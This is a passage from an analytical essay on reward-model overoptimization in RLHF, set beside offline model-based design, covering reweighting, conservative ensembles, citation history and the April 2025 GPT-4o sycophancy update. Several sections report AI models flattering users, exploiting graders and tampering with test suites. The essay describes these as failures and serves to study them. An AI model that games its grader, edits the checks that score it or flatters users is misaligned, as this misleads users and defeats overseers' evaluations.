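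Reweighting also wastes data. By a common estimate, the weighted measurements are equivalent to $\left(\sum w_i\right)^2 / \sum w_i^2$ equally weighted ones. If one of 100 measurements has a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1, the estimate is about 4. Fannjiang and Listgarten therefore flattened the weights in their main experiment by raising them to the power 0.2, which turns a weight of 1,000 into about 4.

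"Autofocused Oracles for Model-Based Design" tested autofocusing on superconductors with six search methods, using a learned model of critical temperature as the ground truth. The median and maximum true temperatures of the highest-rated proposals improved for all six methods. For adaptive sampling, the median rose from 51.5 to 76.4 kelvin, and the chance that such a proposal beat every material in the training data rose from 0.11% to 3.78%. The surrogate's predictions did not always become more accurate. With one method, its typical error grew from 7 to 13 kelvin even though the designs improved. With CMA-ES, which does not keep designs near the training data, the error fell from about 27,000 kelvin to 9,500, still far too large to be useful.

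Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the same correction to reward models. They train a policy until it converges, retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, and then continue training the policy. With $\pi_1$ as the policy that wrote the responses and $\pi_i$ as the current one, each comparison gets the weight

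$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_i(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_1(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_1(y^-\mid x)}.$$

With unlimited comparisons, the weighted reward model provably becomes the best available one for the current policy's responses. An unweighted model remains the best for the starting policy's responses, however much data it has.

On summaries of Reddit posts, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained in three stages beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time according to a gold reward model, compared with 62.9% for ordinary RLHF. The figures were 79.8% and 64.9% for a 6.9-billion-parameter policy. On a chatbot task, the gain was only about 3 percentage points.

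It is less clear that the reweighting caused these gains. At each new stage, Ackermann and colleagues also made the KL penalty measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one, and they reset part of the training algorithm. They tested these changes separately, with one run of each:

| Training on summaries | Wins against reference summaries |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 59.6% |
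| With the reset only | 60.0% |
| With the new KL reference only | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference accounts for about two thirds of the total gain. Reweighting in the two-stage version adds 1.1 points, less than the typical variation between runs in the main experiment. The weights were also nearly uniform, because Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. Probability ratios for whole responses can be far more extreme, but even $e^{100}$ becomes only about 1.1. Larger powers, up to 0.03, gave no clear improvement.

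The same reweighting formula works in both RLHF and design, and one part of it is easier in RLHF. A language model can compute the exact probability of every recorded response, whereas Fannjiang and Listgarten had to estimate $p_0$ from the data. But responses are long, so the ratios vary enormously, and flattening the weights enough to make them usable removes most of the correction. The evidence that the method works is much stronger for superconductor design than for summarization with RLHF.

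### How accurate the reward model is to begin with

The second premise is weaker in RLHF because reward models usually fit their data much less closely than the fluorescent protein network did. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats reward hacking as a problem of decision-making with a misspecified model.

This difference matters most for methods that penalize unfamiliarity. They assume that the model is reliable near the data, so they offer no protection when it ranks two familiar responses in the wrong order. Methods that estimate the error of each prediction are less affected, because noisy or contradictory labels can also raise the estimated error for familiar responses. The difference is therefore relevant to choosing among conservative methods, but it is only a weak reason to reject them all.

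### What people choose and what they want

The fourth premise fails more seriously. Let $f$ be the value that people really want, $g$ the value that their labels express, and $\hat f$ the learned model. The model's total error has two parts:

$$\hat f(x) - f(x) = \big[\hat f(x) - g(x)\big] + \big[g(x) - f(x)\big].$$

The first part of the error is the reward model's failure to predict the labels, which grows as the optimizer leaves the data. Ensembles, conservative training and fresh labels reduce this error or guard against it. The second part is the gap between $g$, which the labels reflect, and the true objective $f$. It remains even when the reward model predicts every label perfectly, and a policy can exploit it just as well. More data can make a conservative method less cautious about this gap, because a lower confidence bound rises towards $g$ as comparisons accumulate, including where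 $g$ is higher than $f$.

In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert calls reward model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" for this reason, and describes overoptimization as a measurement problem rather than a generalization problem. That description fits the second part of the error. The first part is a generalization failure, but in the reward model rather than the policy.

The objective in a design problem can also omit something the designer wants. Kumar and Levine's stroke-width score, for example, did not measure whether an image was still a digit. But a designer can usually list the missing requirements and test for them. In RLHF, it is much harder to list everything that separates a helpful answer from one that merely pleases the reader.

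People's preferences may also shift in response to the models themselves. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) describes a plausible way for a trait to grow stronger with each update: users may favour flattery or emotional warmth, their preferences may drift towards the habits of the models they use, and companies retrain on the resulting feedback. The paper doesn't measure this effect. In protein design, by contrast, a protein's brightness doesn't depend on what earlier searches proposed.

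### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

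OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account within days. The company trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

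Offline evaluations were generally positive, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' reaction. It later called this the wrong decision. Lambert goes a little further than OpenAI and says the new signal overpowered the primary ones. His intuition is that reinforcement learning will always optimize whichever objective is easiest to move.

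Conservatism could have prevented part of such a failure. If users had rewarded mild agreement, a reward model might have scored extreme agreement even higher, and training would then have pushed the policy past anything that users had rated. A penalty on poorly supported responses would have limited that. OpenAI has not published the measurements that would show how much of the sycophancy arose this way. The favourable user tests suggest that much of it did not, because the signal seems to have predicted correctly what users would approve of at first.

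Conservatism would not have fixed the rest, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer at 1 and a flattering one at 0, while the signal from user ratings scores them at 0 and 0.8. With both signals weighted at 1, the candid answer scores higher, 1 to 0.8. With the user signal weighted at 1.5, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.2 to 1. Both kinds of answer are common, so the reward models have plenty of data on each and might be uncertain by only 0.05. Subtracting that from every score lowers both totals by 0.125 and leaves the flattering answer ahead. Another round of thumbs-up ratings would only have confirmed the result. A stronger KL penalty would have reduced the flattery, but also the update's intended improvements.

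OpenAI promised remedies that were mostly better ways of finding out what it wanted: evaluations for sycophancy, more weight on long-term satisfaction, and a willingness to block a release on testers' judgement even when the numbers look good. The gap between labels and intent weakens the case for transferring methods more than any other difference between RLHF and design. Conservative methods remain just as good at what they do, but they can't fix the failures this gap causes, which may be a large share of RLHF's failures.

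### Starting from sensible text

The third premise holds in RLHF, since training moves the policy away from the data. But the policy has a much better starting point than most design searches. Nearly all strings of amino acids are useless, as are nearly all strings of words, but a pretrained language model rarely produces the useless ones. Kim and colleagues say many design methods still rely on fairly simple generative models that ignore much of what is known about proteins, and they recommend pretrained models instead.

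Gao and colleagues offer a related explanation for their finding that a larger policy did not overoptimize more. RLHF with a KL penalty is equivalent to Bayesian inference with the initial policy as the prior, so a larger policy may model good human answers better without optimizing harder against the reward model.

The strong prior changes what the errors look like. A failed design search often produces something visibly broken, like Kumar and Levine's scattered pixels, while an overoptimized chatbot more often produces fluent text that is too long, too cautious or too flattering. The prior doesn't always prevent broken output, though. Lambert's examples of overoptimized output include a model that just repeated the word "JavaScript".

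RLHF has little need to borrow methods for keeping candidates valid from offline model-based optimization, because the reference policy already produces fluent text. That fluency also makes measures of familiarity less informative, since a flattering answer may be about as probable under the reference policy as a candid one. Estimates of the reward model's error may still distinguish the two if the raters' choices reveal the difference.

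### A policy that can model its grader

Gradient ascent on a design uses only the slope of the predicted score. A language model has been trained on a great deal of data about graders, tests and raters' preferences, and it can use what it learned when it writes an answer.

Gao and colleagues did not expect this behavior from their policies in 2022, but models have since become far more capable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes how, as optimization gets stronger, models first exploit the biases of the judge that scores them and eventually tamper with test suites or other parts of the environment. Lambert reports models that exploit graders, test harnesses and tools instead of solving the task. Many of these graders are ordinary programs, so not all of these cases are failures of a learned reward model, but they show what the optimizer can now do.

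In principle, none of this affects the argument for pessimism. If a lower bound holds for every policy, it doesn't matter whether blind search or careful reasoning found the policy that maximizes it. In practice, researchers replace the valid bound with substitutes such as ensemble disagreement, which they have tested mostly against ordinary training. Bukharin and colleagues found that a deliberate attack exposed far more reward model errors than ordinary training did. A policy that can predict which outputs every member of an ensemble will score highly could act as such an attack, even if nobody designed it to. Evidence from protein or robot design is little help in predicting how well the substitutes would hold up, because no optimizer in those fields has tested them in this way.

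Tampering breaks the theory's assumption that the learned objective is a fixed function of the candidate. If a policy can edit the tests that grade it, the function changes along with the candidate, and a lower bound computed beforehand no longer holds. The defence then has to come from access controls and monitoring, which offline design does not cover.

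## Whether RLHF research drew on the earlier work

Similar methods in two fields may have spread from one field to the other, come from a third, or been developed independently. Papers contain three kinds of evidence about which of these happened. The strongest is a *credit*, in which researchers write that they took a method from a named earlier work. A *passing citation* is weaker, because the earlier work appears in the text or reference list but the method doesn't depend on it. *Uncited similarity* is the weakest, because the resemblance is the only evidence.

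RLHF researchers openly took several ideas from control theory and reinforcement learning, including the KL penalty. But the best-known papers on measuring overoptimization and on reward model ensembles don't cite any work on offline model-based optimization.

### The origin of the KL penalty

Control theorists had long studied agents that earn reward but pay a price for departing from a given policy, a setup they call *KL control*. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, brought it to neural networks that generate sequences, and credited it to work from 2007 to 2012 by Todorov, Kappen, Rawlik and others. They trained a network on existing sequences, kept a frozen copy as the prior policy $p$, and trained another copy $q$ to maximize

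$$\frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\big[r(\tau)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

Here $\tau$ is a whole sequence, and a larger $c$ gives the reward less weight. Multiplying the expression by $c$ doesn't change which policy is best, and gives the usual RLHF objective with $c$ in place of $\beta$.

Jaques and colleagues wanted the penalty because they didn't fully trust their rewards. In one application, the network wrote melodies and was rewarded for following rules of music theory, which can't capture everything that makes a tune pleasant. In the other, it wrote strings meant to describe molecules and was rewarded for drug-like properties and ease of synthesis. Many such strings don't describe a possible molecule, and in earlier work by another team, as few as 1% were valid in some cases.

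So an early use of the penalty on neural networks was partly a design task, and invalid designs were one of the problems the penalty was meant to solve. The task was not strictly offline, however, because a program could score any new molecule during training, which removed the need for a surrogate model that extrapolated from old measurements.

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) introduced the offline version in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They recorded people's conversations with more than 40 chatbots over several months, then trained new chatbots from the recordings alone. The rewards came from people's reactions, such as the sentiment of their replies and how long they kept chatting.

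The paper describes the danger much as designers did at about the same time. The learner tends to overrate replies that are rare in the recordings, and offline it can't try them and correct the error. With 20,000 words to choose from at every step, many such errors are possible. Jaques and colleagues therefore penalized divergence from a language model they had already trained on known conversations. They knew of no earlier use of KL control for this purpose in offline learning.

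The dialogue paper also used a deliberately low value estimate, similar to those later used in work on reward model ensembles. Jaques and colleagues ran their value network several times with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and kept the lowest estimate. They described this as pessimism in the face of uncertainty.

Two months later, Ziegler and colleagues wrote that they were following both papers in using a KL constraint. The reasons they gave match too. The penalty has two parts:

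$$-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\big[\log p(\tau)\big] + H(q),$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of the new policy. According to the dialogue paper, the term with $p$ favours realistic replies that are likely to be in the data, and the entropy term prevents the chatbot from repeating a few dull ones. Ziegler and colleagues likewise wanted an entropy bonus and a way to keep the policy where the reward model is valid. They had one further reason of their own. In some tasks their raters judged only the style of a text, so the penalty had to keep it coherent and on topic.

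Ziegler and colleagues clearly borrowed the KL penalty from the earlier work, since they credit that work explicitly and much of their reasoning is the same. However, they did not adopt its lower estimate. They trained their policy on the score of a single reward model, with no allowance for that model's uncertainty.

### What the 2022 measurements cite

Gao and colleagues define overoptimization broadly enough to include the earlier fields. They write about proxy objectives that come from fixed learned models and give reward models as one example. A surrogate model of protein brightness also fits that description.

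None of the more than 50 entries in their reference list concerns offline design, offline reinforcement learning or learned dynamics models. They do cite Taylor's quantilizers among the proposals for reducing overoptimization. They also describe adversarial attacks and robustness as "very closely related fields" and cite eight papers on them, beginning with the one by Szegedy and colleagues that introduced adversarial examples. Their experiment does not depend on quantilizers or on the adversarial research, which they cite only in passing.

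Gao and colleagues come close to citing the earlier work in two places. They name Decision Transformers, a method from offline reinforcement learning, among other kinds of optimization worth studying, but give no reference for it. They also cite a collection of anecdotes from evolutionary computation, which, like offline model-based optimization, produces designs. However, they use it only for examples of *specification gaming*, where a system meets its objective as literally stated but not as intended, and not for anything about models fitted to old data.

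The same reference list also shows why a missing citation doesn't mean that the earlier fields had no influence on this work. Gao and colleagues devote an experiment to the KL penalty, yet they cite neither Ziegler and colleagues nor either of the papers by Jaques. By 2022, the penalty was a routine part of RLHF, and researchers often don't trace the history of routine tools. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) still cites both papers by Jaques. We know from other texts that the influence was real in this case, but without such texts, we can't tell from a missing citation whether the influence was absent or just unrecorded.

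A missing citation also doesn't prove that researchers hadn't read a paper. They may have run out of space or thought the connection was too loose. If they hadn't read it, they may have searched and found nothing, because the two fields use different terms. Someone searching for "reward models" and "overoptimization" would have had trouble finding papers on "surrogate models" and "model inversion".

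The gap in the list does at least show that the paper that set the terms for later research did not refer readers to the conservative methods that designers had published between 2019 and 2021.

### Credits to reinforcement learning in 2023

A year later, Coste and colleagues made the connection to offline reinforcement learning explicit. They credit three earlier works for the rule that subtracts the variance of several reward models' scores. MOPO penalizes uncertainty in learned simulators, a 2021 method by Wu and colleagues uses uncertainty to weight training in offline reinforcement learning, and a method by Brantley and colleagues uses disagreement within an ensemble to help a learner imitate an expert. Coste and colleagues also say that ensembles are especially popular in model-based reinforcement learning, where a reliable estimate of uncertainty is often critical for avoiding distribution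 shift.

The rule keeps the structure of MOPO's penalty but estimates the uncertainty differently, so the citation credits MOPO as a source.

Coste and colleagues' other conservative rule takes the lowest score in the ensemble, and its origin is harder to establish. They credit it to two textbooks on optimization and don't cite Jaques and colleagues, who had used the minimum of several value estimates to train chatbots four years earlier. The textbooks may well be the real source, because worst-case reasoning is so common in optimization.

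Coste and colleagues also cite neither conservative objective models nor any other work on designing from a fixed dataset. This omission is more informative than the one in 2022, because they were looking for conservative methods in other fields and found several, all from reinforcement learning and general optimization.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested a similar rule, which subtracts the standard deviation from the mean. They cite neither MOPO nor anything on learned dynamics models or offline design. But they discuss the paper by Coste and colleagues, which credits MOPO, so they could have picked up the idea indirectly. Both teams also cite a 2017 paper by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues on estimating uncertainty with ensembles of neural networks, as do Kim and colleagues in their review of offline design. A shared source like this can lead researchers in two fields to similar methods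 even if they never read each other's work.

The theory of pessimistic RLHF drew more directly on offline reinforcement learning. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao adapted that field's lower confidence bound to comparisons, with a guarantee of the same form as the one by Jin, Yang and Wang. The approximation they suggest, conservative Q-learning, also comes from offline reinforcement learning. This is the most complete transfer in this history, because the definition of the problem, the principle and the style of guarantee all carried over. The result also reached experimental work to some extent. Eisenstein and colleagues cite it as an alternative to ensembles, but object that it accounts only for the limited number of comparisons and not for differences in pretraining.

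Lambert and Calandra acknowledge their borrowing most openly. They state that the phrase "objective mismatch" comes from model-based reinforcement learning, and they cite the 2020 paper that introduced it, which they wrote with two colleagues. They recommend that RLHF researchers investigate techniques from that field, including better-calibrated probability estimates and the probabilistic training losses that Chua and colleagues used for dynamics models in 2018.

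They borrow the account of objective mismatch from control research, along with a list of solutions to try. But they argue that many of these solutions won't apply directly to RLHF, because control researchers have a true reward from the environment and RLHF researchers don't.

### The reward models of 2025

Some reward models from 2025 closely resemble offline design methods, so if RLHF researchers borrowed anything from offline design, those models are the most likely place to find it.

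The clearest parallel is between the reweighted reward model of Ackermann and colleagues and autofocusing, which Fannjiang and Listgarten published in 2020. Both methods reweight old data to suit the optimizer's current candidates. Ackermann and colleagues don't cite autofocusing or any other work on offline design. They credit the reweighting to a 2000 statistics paper by Shimodaira and note that it is related to a standard correction in reinforcement learning. They take a technique for stabilizing the weights from a 2011 paper co-written by Sugiyama, a member of their team.

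Ackermann and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had investigated whether methods for adapting to distribution shift apply to overoptimization. Fannjiang and Listgarten's autofocusing, published five years earlier, is a counterexample if the claim covers optimization against learned models in general, but not if it covers only overoptimization in RLHF.

The resemblance can be explained without copying, since a researcher who thinks of overoptimization as distribution shift will soon come across importance weighting. Both teams also flatten extreme weights, but each could have taken that idea from Shimodaira's paper, which had already proposed it. It seems more likely that the two methods share a source than that one came from the other.

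Something similar may be true of the pessimistic reward model by Xu, Kang and colleagues, whose training loss closely resembles that of a conservative objective model. But conservative Q-learning has the same structure and came before both, so the idea could have reached RLHF without design research. The adversarially trained reward models by Bukharin, Qian and colleagues may derive from something even older, the adversarial training of image classifiers. The resemblance doesn't establish in either case whether the team learned from design research.

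### Researchers who worked in both fields

Ideas also travel with people, and author lists show who could have carried them. Several researchers moved from learned simulators or offline reinforcement learning to language models:

| Researcher | Design, learned dynamics or offline reinforcement learning | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Levine | Model inversion networks, conservative objective models, conservative Q-learning, MOPO | Implicit language Q-learning |
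| Chelsea Finn | MOPO, COMBO | DPO |
| Stefano Ermon | MOPO | DPO |
| Rafael Rafailov | COMBO | DPO, overoptimization in direct methods |
| Nathan Lambert | Objective mismatch, compounding errors | Objective mismatch in RLHF |
| Roberto Calandra | Objective mismatch, compounding errors, ensembles of dynamics models | Objective mismatch in RLHF |
| Natasha Jaques and Shixiang Gu | Molecule design with a KL penalty | Offline learning from conversations |

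COMBO is a 2021 method that applies the penalty of conservative Q-learning to policies trained with a learned dynamics model. Its authors include Aviral Kumar, Rafailov, Levine and Finn. Kumar had also worked with Levine on model inversion networks, conservative objective models and conservative Q-learning. The Kumar in the reference list of Gao and colleagues is a different person, Ramana Kumar, who wrote about Goodhart's law.

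DPO appeared two years after COMBO. At least three of its six authors, Rafailov, Finn and Ermon, had already worked on methods that make a policy pessimistic about what its data don't cover, yet DPO makes no allowance for the uncertainty of its implied reward. An uncertainty penalty would have made DPO less simple, and simplicity was its appeal, but we can't tell from the author list whether anyone considered that tradeoff.

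Levine is the strongest personal link to offline design, but the language paper in the table, which Levine wrote with Snell and colleagues in 2022, adapts offline Q-learning, not design surrogates, to text. The author lists thus follow much the same pattern as the citations. The researchers had experience of both earlier fields, but the methods that reached language models came from reinforcement learning.

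Lambert and Calandra demonstrably carried an idea from the earlier work into RLHF research, since they wrote papers in both areas and their later paper explicitly credits the earlier one. For the other researchers, the table shows only that such influence was possible.

### Traffic towards design

Designers have borrowed from language model research too. In their review, Kim and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Angermüller and colleagues that trains a sequence generator by reinforcement learning, with a surrogate model's prediction as the reward. RLHF uses the same arrangement, apart from the source of the labels. Also in 2020, Dathathri and colleagues steered a language model's text by using another model's gradients to adjust its internal activations. Kim and colleagues present this as an example of how to guide a generator towards a desired property, but add that designers haven't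 widely adopted it.

Offline model-based optimization has also borrowed vocabulary from reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues explicitly credit the term "reward hacking" to a 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues, which defines it formally for reinforcement learning, and rename it "objective hacking" for designs. This borrowing is recent, and design researchers had been describing the failure in their own words since at least 2019.

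At the very end of the review, Kim and colleagues propose using conservative design methods in language model training. They add that reward hacking could have catastrophic consequences if AI systems become more capable than people, citing a 2025 paper whose first author, Yoshua Bengio, also co-wrote the review.

The proposal is a single paragraph with no experiment. It cites a well-known paper on RLHF and one on training models to reason, but not the measurements by Gao and colleagues or the ensembles of Coste and colleagues. It describes conservative optimization of reward models as a promising idea for the future, although RLHF researchers had been testing a version of it since 2023. Researchers in each field had overlooked the most closely related work in the other.

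A workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning brought together reinforcement learning and black-box optimization, the broader field that includes offline design. This is evidence of contact between the two communities, but it does not show that either has adopted a particular method from the other.
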